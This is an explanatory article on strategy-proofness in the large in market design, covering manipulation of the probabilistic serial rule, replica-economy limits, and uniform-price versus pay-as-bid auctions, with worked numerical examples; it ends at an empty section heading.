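# Strategy-proofness in the large: when market size removes the incentive to misreport preferences

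## Why can a participant gain by misreporting preferences?

Strategy-proofness in the large is a criterion from market design, the branch of economics that studies the rules by which schools, hospitals, auctioneers and governments decide who gets what. Most of these rules rely on what people say they want, and many sometimes reward a person for misreporting it. The criterion concerns whether that reward disappears when a great many people take part. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish named and formally defined it in the 2010s, but economists were already asking in the 1970s how much one trader could gain by lying in a large economy.

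A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an allocation, with or without payments. A sealed-bid auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. A participant's *type* is their true preferences, which nobody else can see, and their *report* is whatever they submit. A student who prefers the school across town but ranks the local one first misreports their type.

In the early 1960s, Leonid Hurwicz was the first to separate the rule for allocating goods from the people subject to it. He had in mind an old debate over socialism, about whether a central office could learn what many people privately know and use it to allocate goods without waste. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) recounts how his framework treated the competitive market as one mechanism among many. Economists expect such a market to reach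 a *competitive equilibrium* (also called Walrasian), meaning prices at which everyone's preferred affordable purchases add up to the supply. If the equilibrium price of apples is $2 a kilo, growers want to sell exactly as many kilos at that price as shoppers want to buy.

Suppose an office collects everyone's demand schedule and computes those prices. A grower who owns half the apples has a reason to understate how much she wants to sell. The office then computes a higher price for apples, and the extra she earns on the apples she still sells may exceed what she loses by selling fewer.

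A mechanism is *strategy-proof* (SP) if truthful reporting is at least as good as any other report, at every market size and whatever the others report. Random priority is the standard example. Participants draw lots for a place in a queue, and each in turn takes their favourite remaining item. Nobody's report affects their own place in the queue or what the people ahead of them take, so naming a false favourite can only hurt them. Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, note that it is widely used to assign university housing and places in public schools.

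### A rule under which lying can pay

Random priority can leave mutually beneficial trades undone, which is why anyone would consider a rule that is not SP. Suppose four people each want one of two rooms, *a* and *b*, and two of them prefer *a* while the other two prefer *b*. Che and Kojima calculate that, over the 24 possible queues, each person gets their favourite room with probability 5/12 and the other room with probability 1/12. Everyone would gain if each person who prefers *a* swapped their 1/12 chance of *b* for a 1/12 chance of *a* held by someone who prefers *b*. These trades are possible because two people with the same taste are sometimes first in the queue, and the second then takes the room they like less.

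Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed the *probabilistic serial* rule, which removes this waste. It treats each item as one unit of probability that people can eat. From time 0 to time 1, each person eats their favourite remaining item at a speed of one unit per unit of time. The share of an item that a person has eaten by time 1 is their probability of receiving it, and a lottery with these probabilities then settles who gets what. In the two-room example, both rooms run out at time 1/2, so each person has an even chance of getting their favourite room and no chance of getting the other.

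The probabilistic serial rule is not strategy-proof. Bogomolnaia and Moulin gave a small example, which Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020) reprint with utilities in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*. There are three agents and one copy each of three items. Agent 1 ranks them *b, a, c*, agent 2 ranks them *a, b, c*, and agent 3 ranks them *a, c, b*. Agent 1 values *b* at 1, *a* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.

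If all three report truthfully, agent 1 starts on *b* while the other two share *a*, finishing it at time 1/2. Agent 2 then joins agent 1 on *b*, and they finish the remaining half at time 3/4. Agent 1 spends the last quarter on *c*, which she does not value. She has eaten 3/4 of *b*, for an expected utility of 0.75.

If agent 1 claims to prefer *a* to *b*, all three agents start on *a*, which is gone at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then move to *b*, which nobody has touched, and finish it together at time 5/6. Agent 1 ends with 1/3 of *a* and 1/2 of *b*, which gives her 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80.

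| Agent 1 reports | *a* runs out at | *b* runs out at | Her shares of *a, b, c* | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b, a, c* (true) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
| *a, b, c* (false) | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.80 |

The lie works partly because both rivals eat *a* first, so agent 1 can leave *b* until later but not *a*. It also requires that her own eating change when the items run out. By joining the others on *a* she exhausts it sooner, and by staying off *b* at the start she makes it last longer. If *a* ran out at 1/2 and *b* at 3/4 whatever she did, eating *a* first would give her half of *a* and a quarter of *b*, worth 0.70, and she would do better to be honest. She is *pivotal*, meaning that her report alone can change a price or, as here, an aggregate result that acts like one.

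Her misreport also leaves her with less utility than she could have had at the new running-out times. Eating honestly against those times would have given her *b* for 5/6 of the clock and a utility of 0.83. Azevedo and Budish (2011), in *Strategyproofness for "Price Takers" as a Desideratum for Market Design*, observe that this is the general pattern in a large class of mechanisms, where a participant who gains by lying moves the prices, or the statistics that act like prices, far enough to make up for receiving a bundle that suits false preferences.

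Agent 1's lie harms agent 3, whose chance of getting *a*, their favourite, falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Whether agent 1 gains depends on how close her values for her two good items are. If *v* is her value for *a*, the lie gives her an expected value of 1/2 + *v*/3, compared with 3/4 for the truth, so she gains only when *v* is above 0.75.

This calculation is *ex post*, meaning that agent 1 knows exactly how agents 2 and 3 have ranked the items when she chooses her report. In an *interim* calculation, she knows only her own type and a probability distribution of the others' reports, which can reverse the answer. Suppose she thinks each of the six possible rankings equally likely for each of the other two agents. Over the 36 combinations, she gets an expected share of about 0.66 of the item she ranks first and about 0.24 of the item she ranks second, whichever items they are. Reporting truthfully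 is then worth about 0.87 to her, and the same lie about 0.83. No other report does better than the truth either, because the truth gives her the largest expected share of the item she values most. If she were instead nearly certain of the rankings in the example, lying would again be better for her.

### Why designers want truth to be safe

An SP mechanism is attractive mostly because agent 1 could skip all of this arithmetic. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, give four reasons why designers value the property. The first is robustness. Reporting truthfully is best whatever a participant believes about the others, so designers can predict behavior without guessing those beliefs. The usual alternative is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best given the others' strategies and a commonly known distribution of types. In a first-price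 auction, where the winner pays their own bid, people bid less than the item is worth to them, by an amount that depends on what they expect the others to bid. The equilibrium prediction fails if their expectations are wrong or if they have a different equilibrium in mind.

The second benefit of strategy-proofness is simplicity, since nobody has to spend time finding out what others want. This also makes the rule fairer in one way. Under a manipulable school-admission rule, parents with the time and contacts to learn which schools fill up early have an advantage over parents who just write down their true ranking. Finally, a city that collects truthful rankings knows which schools families actually want, whereas strategically adjusted rankings may mislead it.

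SP is also very demanding. A mechanism fails if one participant can gain even a tiny amount under a single configuration of preferences, however unlikely that configuration is and however hard it would be to spot. Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, calls the requirement unnecessarily robust because manipulating takes information and effort, so people will not do it at every opportunity. This strictness matters because a series of impossibility theorems shows that SP often requires giving up other important properties.

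Hurwicz proved the earliest of these impossibility results in 1972. He showed that when two traders exchange divisible goods, no strategy-proof rule is both efficient (no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off) and sure to leave each trader at least as well off as without trade. Competitive equilibrium has both properties, so it cannot be strategy-proof. Later authors dropped the condition that nobody may lose from trading and showed that, with two traders, every strategy-proof and efficient rule is a dictatorship.

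Two traders are enough to illustrate what Tierney calls a "contamination effect". Suppose a strategy-proof rule gives everything to trader 1 for some pair of reports. Trader 1 must then get everything whatever they report, since otherwise they would sometimes gain by switching to the report that gets them everything. Trader 2 must get nothing whatever they report, since otherwise they would gain by changing their report. If the rule wastes no goods, its outcome for that one pair of reports therefore forces it to give trader 1 everything for every pair.

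The strategy-proof (SP) rules for exchange economies are rather rigid. Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, characterised these rules and found that they amount to trading in a finite number of proportions specified in advance. The terms of trade therefore cannot adjust freely to what people want, and that adjustment is the main thing one hopes for from prices.

Similar limits apply in other settings. In matching, the usual aim is *stability*, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Alvin Roth showed in 1982 that no SP mechanism always produces a stable matching. When each participant receives several items, as when students fill a timetable with courses, the only SP mechanisms that are efficient once the lottery is over are again dictatorships, according to results by Szilvia Pápai and others that Azevedo and Budish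 cite. One student picks a whole timetable, then the next student picks from what remains. Random priority also works this way, and people accept it when each of them takes a single item. When each student takes five courses, a student with a bad draw picks late for all five.

Even for single items, Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with four or more agents and items, no SP mechanism can both treat people with identical preferences equally and avoid the kind of waste seen in the two-room case. *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025) reports a 2020 result by Chun and Yun that the impossibility holds even under a weaker SP requirement.

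### Two restaurants

A designer often has to choose between a strategy-proof mechanism with serious faults and a better one that someone could manipulate in some cases. Azevedo and Budish begin their 2011 draft by objecting that the term "manipulable" covers very different cases, and they illustrate this with a diner who prefers chicken to fish.

A diner's order of chicken at a restaurant could conceivably set off a chain of events in the world chicken market that raises the restaurant's price tomorrow. If so, a diner who plans to come back might do better to order fish today, even if they prefer chicken, so ordering from a menu is not strategy-proof. Nobody would object to restaurants on this ground. Selling the chicken together with a derivatives contract on global chicken prices would make the order truly strategy-proof, but "Strategy-proofness in the Large" reports no proposal to do this.

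In the second restaurant, the diner orders chicken, but it has run out. She asks for fish instead, and the waiter refuses because the restaurant considers only first choices. Suppose she values chicken at 10, fish at 8 and going hungry at 0, fish is always available, and there is an even chance that the chicken is gone. Ordering chicken honestly is worth 5 to her on average, while pretending to prefer fish is worth 8. She can gain from the lie without influencing how popular the chicken is, as long as she has a rough idea of its popularity. The draft compares this restaurant to a rule that Boston used for assigning school places, under which the good schools had mostly filled up by the time second choices counted.

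Azevedo and Budish call the second diner's lie a first-order manipulation, meaning one that persists however large the market grows. The first diner's lie is a second-order manipulation, which vanishes as the market grows. The criterion they went on to develop, strategy-proofness in the large, rules out only first-order manipulations. Agent 1's lie under the probabilistic serial rule looks like the chicken-price case, since she gained only because she could change when the items ran out. Kojima and Manea (2010) confirmed this in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, showing that an agent with given utilities cannot gain by lying once there are enough copies of every item.

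## What happens to the gain when the economy is copied many times?

Under the probabilistic serial rule, agent 1 gained by lying because her own eating could change when the items ran out. Adding people ought to weaken that power, and the oldest way to do this in economic theory is to copy everyone. A *replica economy* contains the same number of copies of every participant and every good in an original economy. Three copies of a village with two apple growers have six growers and three times as many shoppers and apples. The mix of tastes and the goods per person stay the same, so a price that cleared the original market also clears the larger one, but each trader is a smaller part of it.

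Francis Edgeworth used this device in 1881 to ask when bargaining would end at market prices. HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture* quotes his plan to observe "the effect of continually introducing into the field additional competitors". He worked with two goods and two types of trader, and studied what economists now call the *core*, the allocations that no group of traders could improve on by leaving and trading only among themselves. A dissatisfied trader can only refuse to deal when there is one trader of each type, but once the economy is copied, two traders of one type can leave with one of the other. Such uneven groups can upset bargains that a lone pair would have accepted.

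Some eighty years later, as Lopes and Turchick recount, Herbert Scarf and Gerard Debreu proved the result for any finite number of goods and traders in the original economy. As Weller (1979) states it in *Limit Theorems on the Core of a Many Good Economy*, the core converges to the set of competitive allocations if the number of types stays fixed and equal numbers of traders of each type join.

An allocation is in the core if no group could do better by leaving the market and trading its own goods among its members. A grower who lies about how much she wants to sell stays in the market and changes the price, so whether an allocation is in the core doesn't determine whether she gains from lying.

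### One grower among many

Suppose the original village has two growers, and its shoppers together buy 24 − 2*p* kilos of apples at a price of *p* dollars. Each grower would give away eight kilos, but she values each further kilo more than the last, so at price *p* she wants to sell 8 + *p* kilos. A central office that collects these schedules sets a price of $2, at which each grower sells ten kilos.

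One grower now claims she will sell only eight kilos at any price. The other still offers 8 + *p*, so the office solves 16 + *p* = 24 − 2*p* and sets a price of $2.67. The first grower takes in $21.33 instead of $20 and keeps two kilos worth a total of $2 to her, so she gains $3.33 by lying.

With *k* copies of the village, each dollar added to the price leads the 2*k* − 1 honest growers to offer 2*k* − 1 more kilos in total and the *k* groups of shoppers to buy 2*k* fewer. If the lying grower holds back two kilos, the price therefore rises by 2/(4*k* − 1) dollars, which is 67 cents in the original village and about 5 cents with ten copies. At that size, the lie would leave her $1.59 worse off than honesty. Her best lie is to hold back about a quarter of a kilo, which gains her 3 cents.

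With *k* copies of the economy, the most she can gain is 50/(16*k*² − 1) dollars, which is $3.33 for one copy, 79 cents for two and 35 cents for three. Doubling the number of copies roughly halves her influence on the price and cuts her gain to about a quarter. Some tiny lie is still profitable at every size, but the gain eventually becomes too small for anyone to bother.

Her effect on the total quantity does not fade in the same way. When she holds back two kilos, shoppers buy 1.33 kilos less in the original village and still 1.03 kilos less with ten copies, because the price rise is smaller but reaches more people. Trammell argues in *Ethical Consumerism* that a consumer who cares how many animals farmers raise for meat keeps her influence on supply even when her influence on prices has gone. The results below apply to traders who care only about what they themselves end up with.

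### The theorem of 1976

The apple market has straight-line schedules and a single price. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied consumers in exchange economies more generally. Their manipulator takes as given everyone else's combined excess demand, which is what they want to buy minus what they want to sell at each price. Like a monopolist, she uses her announced demand to move the price in her favour. Her gain is the extra utility she gets compared with announcing her true demand as a price taker.

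They noted that reporting truthfully is generally not her best reply. They then showed that the gain goes to zero as the number of consumers grows if either the economy grows by replication or the growing economies converge to a limit at which the *equilibrium price correspondence* is continuous. This correspondence assigns to each economy the set of all prices that would clear its markets, since there may be several. It is continuous at an economy if a slight change in the mix of traders changes that set only slightly.

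Suppose an economy is copied *k* times, one consumer lies, and the office finds a price that clears the market given her false report. At that price, the honest demands of all the traders would fail to balance only by the difference between her true demand and her claimed one. Her budget limits that difference, so the imbalance per copy shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, and the price nearly clears the honest economy. If demand varies continuously with prices, a price that nearly clears the market is close to one that clears it exactly. The copied economy has the same clearing prices as the original, so the liar ends up with almost the same budget as she would have had in some honest equilibrium. Her true demand is by definition her best choice from that budget, so she can gain very little by lying.

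When the added agents are not exact copies of the original ones, each economy in the sequence has its own clearing prices. The price that results from a misreport still approaches a clearing price of the limit economy, but a particular large economy may have no clearing price under truthful reports near that price. The continuity condition rules this out.

The sketch is incomplete even for exact copies. It compares the liar's outcome with *some* honest equilibrium near the price she caused, but if several prices clear the market, the office might have chosen a quite different one had she told the truth.

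In *Incentives for Competitive Responses in Replicated Economies*, Rashid (1991) later gave a simple proof of the replication result and extended it to economies with infinitely many agents of finitely many types, and to economies with a countable infinity of goods.

A year after the theorem appeared, Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compared it with other justifications for assuming that traders take prices as given. He thought these approaches complementary, because a defence of price-taking has to consider every feasible way of departing from it, and he proposed a taxonomy of such departures. This seems right, since the core results deal with groups that leave the market, while the 1976 theorem deals with one person who misstates a demand schedule. Neither covers, for instance, several people who stay in the market and lie together.

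### Copying the three-agent example

The same dilution occurs in rules without prices. In the three-agent example, agent 1 values *b* at 1, *a* at 0.9 and *c* at 0, and gains by claiming to prefer *a*. The copied economy has *k* copies of each agent and each item.

If everyone is honest, the 2*k* agents who prefer *a* have eaten all of it by time 1/2. By then the *k* copies of agent 1 have eaten half of the *b*. The *k* copies of agent 2 join them, and together they finish the remaining *k*/2 units at time 3/4. Each copy of agent 1 has then eaten 3/4 of a unit of *b*, worth 0.75, whatever *k* is.

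Suppose a single copy of agent 1 claims to prefer *a*. Now 2*k* + 1 agents start on *a* and finish it at time *k*/(2*k* + 1). Meanwhile the other *k* − 1 copies of agent 1 have been eating *b*, of which *k*(*k* + 2)/(2*k* + 1) units remain. The liar and the *k* copies of agent 2 now join them, which makes 2*k* eaters, and they need a further (*k* + 2)/(4*k* + 2) of the clock to finish it. The liar therefore receives *k*/(2*k* + 1) of *a* and (*k* + 2)/(4*k* + 2) of *b*. Her utility is

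0.9*k*/(2*k* + 1) + (0.5*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1) = (1.4*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1).

| Copies *k* | *a* runs out at | *b* runs out at | Utility from lying | Utility from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.786 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.750 |

If the running-out times stayed the same, she would lose 0.05 by eating in the wrong order, however many copies there are. By shifting those times, she gains back 0.3/(2*k* + 1), which is 0.10 with one copy, 0.06 with two and 0.043 with three. With three or more copies, she gains less than she loses, so the lie no longer helps her.

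The grower's gain never quite reached zero because she could always tell a smaller lie. Agent 1, however, can only submit a ranking, and her loss from swapping two items is the same no matter how large the market is.

The number of copies needed to remove her incentive to lie depends on how close her two values are. If *a* is worth *v* to her instead of 0.9, lying gives her (*vk* + *k*/2 + 1)/(2*k* + 1). This is no more than the 3/4 she gets from telling the truth when *vk* + *k*/2 + 1 ≤ 3*k*/2 + 3/4, which simplifies to *k* ≥ 1/(4(1 − *v*)). She therefore needs three copies for *v* = 0.9, 25 for 0.99 and 250 for 0.999. No single number of copies is enough for every *v* below 1, which is why Kojima and Manea's result concerns an agent with given utilities. Even when lying still helps her, she gains less than 1/(8*k* + 4), or about 0.012 with ten copies.

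### A continuum of traders

Economists often skip the copying and study the limit directly. Robert Aumann's 1964 model has a *continuum* of traders, as many as there are points on a line. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, explains that an individual in a finite economy nearly always has some influence over prices, which calls into question the assumption that people take prices as given. A continuum avoids this problem because each trader's influence is exactly zero.

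Truth-telling then becomes exactly optimal as well. Córdoba and Hammond (1998) explain why in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*. One person's false report does not alter the statistical distribution of types, so the office computes the same prices as before. The liar can only obtain the trade intended for some other type. Under competitive prices everyone chooses from the same list of trades, those in which purchases cost no more than sales bring in, so an honest report already gives her the trade she prefers from that list. Any competitive rule is therefore strategy-proof in a continuum.

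Peter Hammond had found a more general version in *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979). According to Azevedo and Budish, he showed that in a continuum exchange economy a rule is strategy-proof whenever no trader prefers another's allocation to their own.

*Markets as Constraints* (Hammond, 1987) also covers a case that the 1976 theorem leaves open, in which several people lie together and then trade secretly among themselves. In a continuum economy, no finite group can gain this way if everyone faces the same linear prices and people whom the office cannot tell apart have the same budget. Linear prices rule out quantity discounts, for example, which would tempt one member to buy for the whole group.

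It is less clear how well results for a continuum apply to a large finite economy. Córdoba and Hammond complained that the exact results had no good finite counterparts. Jackson and Barbera's result limits strategy-proof exchange to fixed trading proportions. Adding traders allows more of these proportions, but even in the limit they cover a negligible part of the possible allocations. Exactly strategy-proof rules of this kind therefore do not approach competitive equilibrium as the economy grows, even though competitive equilibrium is strategy-proof in a continuum.

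Córdoba and Hammond avoid this by giving up equal treatment and exactness. They draw the traders at random and set one aside to absorb any imbalance between purchases and sales. They split the rest into two groups and use each group's reports to set the terms on which the other group trades, so nobody influences their own prices. A fee that rises with trade size helps keep the set-aside trader from having to supply more than they can. As the economy grows, everyone else's allocation approaches the competitive one. For nearly all well-behaved economies, the probability that someone could gain by lying while the others are honest goes to zero.

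### A price that one bidder can always move

Copying the economy does not always remove the gain from misreporting. Azevedo and Budish give an example with a *uniform-price auction*, in which every winner pays the same price per unit. There are two identical units for each bidder, and the auctioneer charges the highest price at which demand covers supply. One bidder knows that all the others will bid for two units at $100 each. If she also asks for two units at $100, demand equals supply and the price is $100. If she asks for only one, a unit is left over at every positive price, so the price drops to zero, however many bidders there are.

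Suppose she values each unit at $100. If she bids honestly, she pays $200 for two units worth $200 to her and gains nothing. If she asks for only one unit, she gets it free and gains $100. If the lowest bid allowed is $1, she can do even better by bidding $1 for both units. Demand then covers supply at $1 but not at any higher price, so she pays $2 for units worth $200 to her.

The example violates the continuity condition of the 1976 theorem. When every bid is for two units at $100, any price from zero to $100 clears the market. If a single bidder asks for one unit fewer, only a price of zero does, even though the change is negligible relative to the market. This happens because demand initially equals supply exactly and all the bidders drop out at the same price. If the others' values were spread out, losing one unit of demand would move the price only to a neighbouring bid.

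This auction also meets the theorem's other condition, growth by exact copying, and it shows why the gap in the proof sketch matters. Honest bids would support the manipulated price of zero, so the bidder gains nothing compared with that honest equilibrium, although the auctioneer would have chosen $100 if everyone had bid honestly. Copying prevents a lie from moving the price far outside the range that honest bids support, but a bidder may still be able to move it from one end of that range to the other. Azevedo and Budish's own criterion has the market grow by random draws instead, which makes such an exact balance unlikely.

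### Charging the lowest clearing price

Tajika and Kazumura (2016), in *Non-manipulability of Walrasian mechanisms in economies with a large number of objects*, proved that always charging the lowest clearing price can remove the gain entirely in auctions of identical objects. They assume that each buyer's payoff is the value of what they receive minus what they pay, that a further unit is never worth more to a buyer than the one before, and that all values are whole multiples of some smallest amount. Under this rule, if the number of copies exceeds the largest number of units that any buyer receives in the original economy, no buyer in the copied economy can gain by lying while the others are honest. The 1976 theorem only bounds the gain.

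Their proof compares the auction with the *Vickrey mechanism*, which is strategy-proof and charges each buyer the value that the other participants lose because she takes part. When both rules allocate the units the same way, a buyer never pays less at a competitive price than she would under Vickrey. If the two payments are equal when everyone is honest, a buyer cannot gain by lying in the auction, because she would do no better there than by telling the same lie under Vickrey, where lying is no better than honesty.

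Copying the economy makes the bills equal. The lowest clearing price equals the highest value that anyone places on one more unit, say $7. With *K* copies, at least *K* buyers value their next unit at $7. If a buyer who holds fewer than *K* units leaves, each of her units can go to a different one of these buyers, who gains exactly $7 from it. Her presence therefore costs the others $7 per unit, which is also what she pays.

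The highest clearing price has no such protection, because it equals the lowest value that any winner reports for their last unit, and one winner can lower that alone. In Tajika and Kazumura's example, each copy has two units and two buyers, who each want up to two. One buyer values the units at $1 apiece and the other at $2, so the second buyer wins both, and any price from $1 to $2 clears the market. If the auctioneer charges the highest price, a single winner can report a value of $1.50 and bring the price down to $1.50, saving 50 cents on each of her two units, however many copies there are. If the auctioneer charges the lowest price, she pays $1 a unit and cannot reduce it, because the price would fall only if all the losing buyers changed their bids.

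In the $100 auction, the lowest clearing price is zero even when everyone bids honestly, so with enough copies of the economy nobody has a reason to lie. The seller earns nothing from goods that every bidder values at $100, which may be a large sacrifice to make for honest bids.

If the number of goods increases but the number of buyers does not, the gain from misreporting can grow. Tajika and Kazumura give an example with two buyers and *x* units. The first buyer values her first unit at $20 and each later one at $10, and the second values his first unit at $25 and each later one at $5. He receives one unit, she receives the rest, and each unit sells at the lowest clearing price, $10. If she claims that later units are worth only $8 to her, she still receives *x* − 1 units but pays $8 for each, which saves her 2(*x* − 1) dollars.

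Some real auctions have many objects and few bidders. Tajika and Kazumura mention an American radio spectrum auction with nearly 1,600 objects and only 70 bidders. In their two-buyer example, a single copy of the first buyer would be enough to stop the lie, because the copy would take any number of further units at $10 and the price could not fall below that. Their general condition would require as many copies as there are units in the original economy, which can be far more than a particular market needs.

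## What does strategy-proofness in the large require?

The results above use different models of a large market. Postlewaite and Roberts copied a whole economy, Hammond worked with a continuum of traders, and Tajika and Kazumura needed both exact copies and the lowest clearing price. A city that wants to know whether a new rule for assigning school places would give parents a reason to lie cannot easily use any of these results. Azevedo and Budish wanted one definition that would apply to auctions, school places and matching, so they began with a model general enough to cover all three.

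### Types, outcomes and mechanisms

A market has *n* participants, each with a type *t* from a finite list *T*. Each participant receives an outcome from a finite list *X*. An outcome includes everything a person gets and what they pay, so "three units at $6 each" is one outcome in an auction. Each type has a utility function *u*ₜ, which assigns every outcome a value from 0 to 1 and every lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. People care only about their own outcome, and how much they value it does not depend on what others know or want.

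The two lists stay the same as the market grows, while the supply can grow with *n*. An auction might offer two units per bidder, so 200 units for 100 bidders and 20,000 for 10,000. Because the largest possible order stays the same size, the model excludes a bidder who wants a tenth of the supply however large the market gets. A fixed list of types also fits matching markets poorly, because doctors and hospitals have more possible partners to rank as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish call this an important limitation.

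A mechanism consists of one function Φₙ for each market size *n*, which turns a list of *n* reports into a lottery over feasible allocations. The basic model assumes that the mechanism is *anonymous*, meaning that a person's outcome depends only on their own report and on how many of the others made each possible report. If two bidders swapped bids, they would swap results.

### The definition in symbols

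Let *r* stand for the list of the other *n* − 1 reports, and Φₙ(*t*, *r*) for the lottery that a person faces after reporting *t*. A mechanism is strategy-proof (SP) if

*u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t*, *r*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[Φₙ(*t′*, *r*)] for every *n*, *t*, *t′* and *r*.

The left side is what a person of type *t* expects from reporting truthfully, and the right side is what the same person expects from claiming to be type *t′*. The inequality must hold for every *r*, however unlikely, so a single very improbable list of reports is enough to violate it.

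Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) replaces the known list with a guess. Let *m* be a probability distribution over types, and suppose that each of the others' reports is an independent draw from *m*. The *interim allocation* is the average over all the lists that such draws could produce:

φₙ(*t*, *m*) = Σ Pr(*r*) · Φₙ(*t*, *r*).

The sum runs over every possible list *r*, and Pr(*r*) is the probability that *n* − 1 draws from *m* produce *r*. The average over 36 combinations in the three-agent example was an interim allocation, with *n* = 3 and *m* giving each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6.

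A mechanism is SP-L if, for every full-support distribution *m* and every ε > 0, there is a market size *n*₀ such that

*u*ₜ[φₙ(*t*, *m*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[φₙ(*t′*, *m*)] − ε for every *n* ≥ *n*₀ and every *t* and *t′*.

*Full support* means that *m* gives every type on the list a positive probability. ε is the largest gain from lying that the definition allows. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is a hundredth of the scale. *n*₀ is the market size beyond which nobody can gain more than ε by lying. It may depend on *m* as well as on ε, so a single market size need not be large enough for every distribution. Azevedo and Budish call a mechanism that fails the test *manipulable in the large*.

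For most mechanisms, φₙ(*t*, *m*) converges to a limit φ∞(*t*, *m*) as *n* grows. The condition then reduces to *u*ₜ[φ∞(*t*, *m*)] ≥ *u*ₜ[φ∞(*t′*, *m*)], with no ε, so truthful reporting is exactly optimal in the limit. A 2016 version of the paper by Azevedo and Budish presented this form first and considered only mechanisms that have limits. To give an example of a mechanism without a limit, they had to invent an auction that charges a uniform price when *n* is even and makes winners pay their own bids when *n* is odd.

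The definition relaxes SP by allowing a small gain from lying and by judging a lie on its average result. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014), which compares several relaxations of SP for rules that give each person one item, treats the averaging as a further weakening beyond the shrinking gain. The averaging matters most when a lie brings a very large gain against a few particular lists of reports.

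### Why the market grows by random draws

Suppose you and ten other people each toss a coin, and a price is high if more than half the coins land heads and low otherwise. Your coin decides the price only if the other ten split five and five, which happens about 25% of the time. With 100 other people, the chance of an exact split is 8%, and with 1,000 it is 2.5%.

If the group instead grows by copying a pair of people, one who shows heads and one who shows tails, the others always split evenly, and your coin decides the price however many copies there are. The bidder in the $100 auction was in this position, because copying preserved an exact balance between demand and supply. Random draws can still produce such a balance, and lying may then benefit the participant a lot. But the balance becomes rarer as the market grows, and the participant cannot tell in advance whether it will occur.

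When a coin is tossed many times, one more toss barely changes the probability of each possible number of heads. Azevedo and Budish prove that, in a large market, one person's report likewise barely changes the probability of each possible distribution of reports, provided the reports are drawn from a full-support distribution. They treat this result as a broader form of price-taking. A bidder in a large auction may be quite unsure what the price will be, but she can treat the probability of each price as outside her control. The same applies to the times at which objects run out in the probabilistic serial rule and, in some matching models, to cutoffs, meaning how desirable a person must be to obtain a given partner. The 2011 draft by Azevedo and Budish called the property strategyproofness for "price takers", with quotation marks because the mechanism need not have prices.

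### Two auctions in the limit

Government bond auctions usually take one of two forms, the uniform-price auction and the pay-as-bid auction, in which each winner pays their own bid. Neither is strategy-proof. Azevedo and Budish use both to illustrate their definition, and a numerical example shows how they differ in the large-market limit.

Suppose an auction has two units for sale per bidder. A bidder's type consists of her value per unit, from $1 to $10 in whole dollars, and the largest number of units she wants, from 0 to 9. She values every unit up to that number equally. The other bidders' bids are independent draws, with all 100 combinations of value and quantity equally likely. The average bidder wants 4.5 units, and half of the bidders offer $6 or more, so demand averages 2.25 units per bidder at $6 and 1.8 at $7. The clearing price is the highest price at which demand covers supply,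 so in a large market it is $6 with probability close to one.

Bidders who offer more than $6 receive everything they ask for, which uses 1.8 of the two units available per bidder. Orders at exactly $6 total 0.45 units per bidder, but only 0.2 remain, so these bidders receive 4/9 of their orders on average. Both auctions share out the units this way. The results for a bidder who values a unit at $10 are as follows.

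| Her bid | Share of her order she receives | Gain per unit ordered, uniform price | Gain per unit ordered, pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (true) | all | $4.00 | $0 |
| $8 | all | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| $7 | all | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| $6 | 4/9 | $1.78 | $1.78 |
| $5 | none | $0 | $0 |

In the uniform-price auction, the price is $6 whatever she bids, so she can't do better than bidding truthfully. If she asked for fewer units than she wants, she would give up $4 on each unit she went without, and if she asked for more, she would pay $6 for units that are worthless to her. A bidder whose value is below $6 could win units only by paying more than they are worth to her. The same reasoning applies to any other full-support distribution, with a different price in place of $6, so the uniform-price auction is SP-L.

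In the pay-as-bid auction, an honest bid earns the bidder nothing, while a bid of $7 earns her $3 a unit, and this gain does not shrink as the market grows. To get it, she only has to know roughly what the clearing price will be. A mechanism is manipulable in the large if misreporting remains beneficial under even one distribution, so the pay-as-bid auction fails. If the others shade their bids too, the clearing price falls, but an honest bid still earns nothing.

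The price in the uniform-price auction need not settle on a single number. Suppose the auctioneer offers 2.25 units per bidder, say 900 units to 400 bidders. Average demand at $6 now equals supply. However large the market, actual demand at $6 meets or exceeds supply about half the time, and the price is then $6. Otherwise it is $5.

A single bidder affects the toss only if the others' demand lands within a few units of supply, and the probability of that goes to zero as the market grows. Bidding truthfully therefore remains optimal in the limit. Someone who values a unit at $6 gains an average of 50 cents a unit by bidding $6, because she pays $5 half the time. She would gain almost nothing by bidding $5.

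### Stronger and weaker demands

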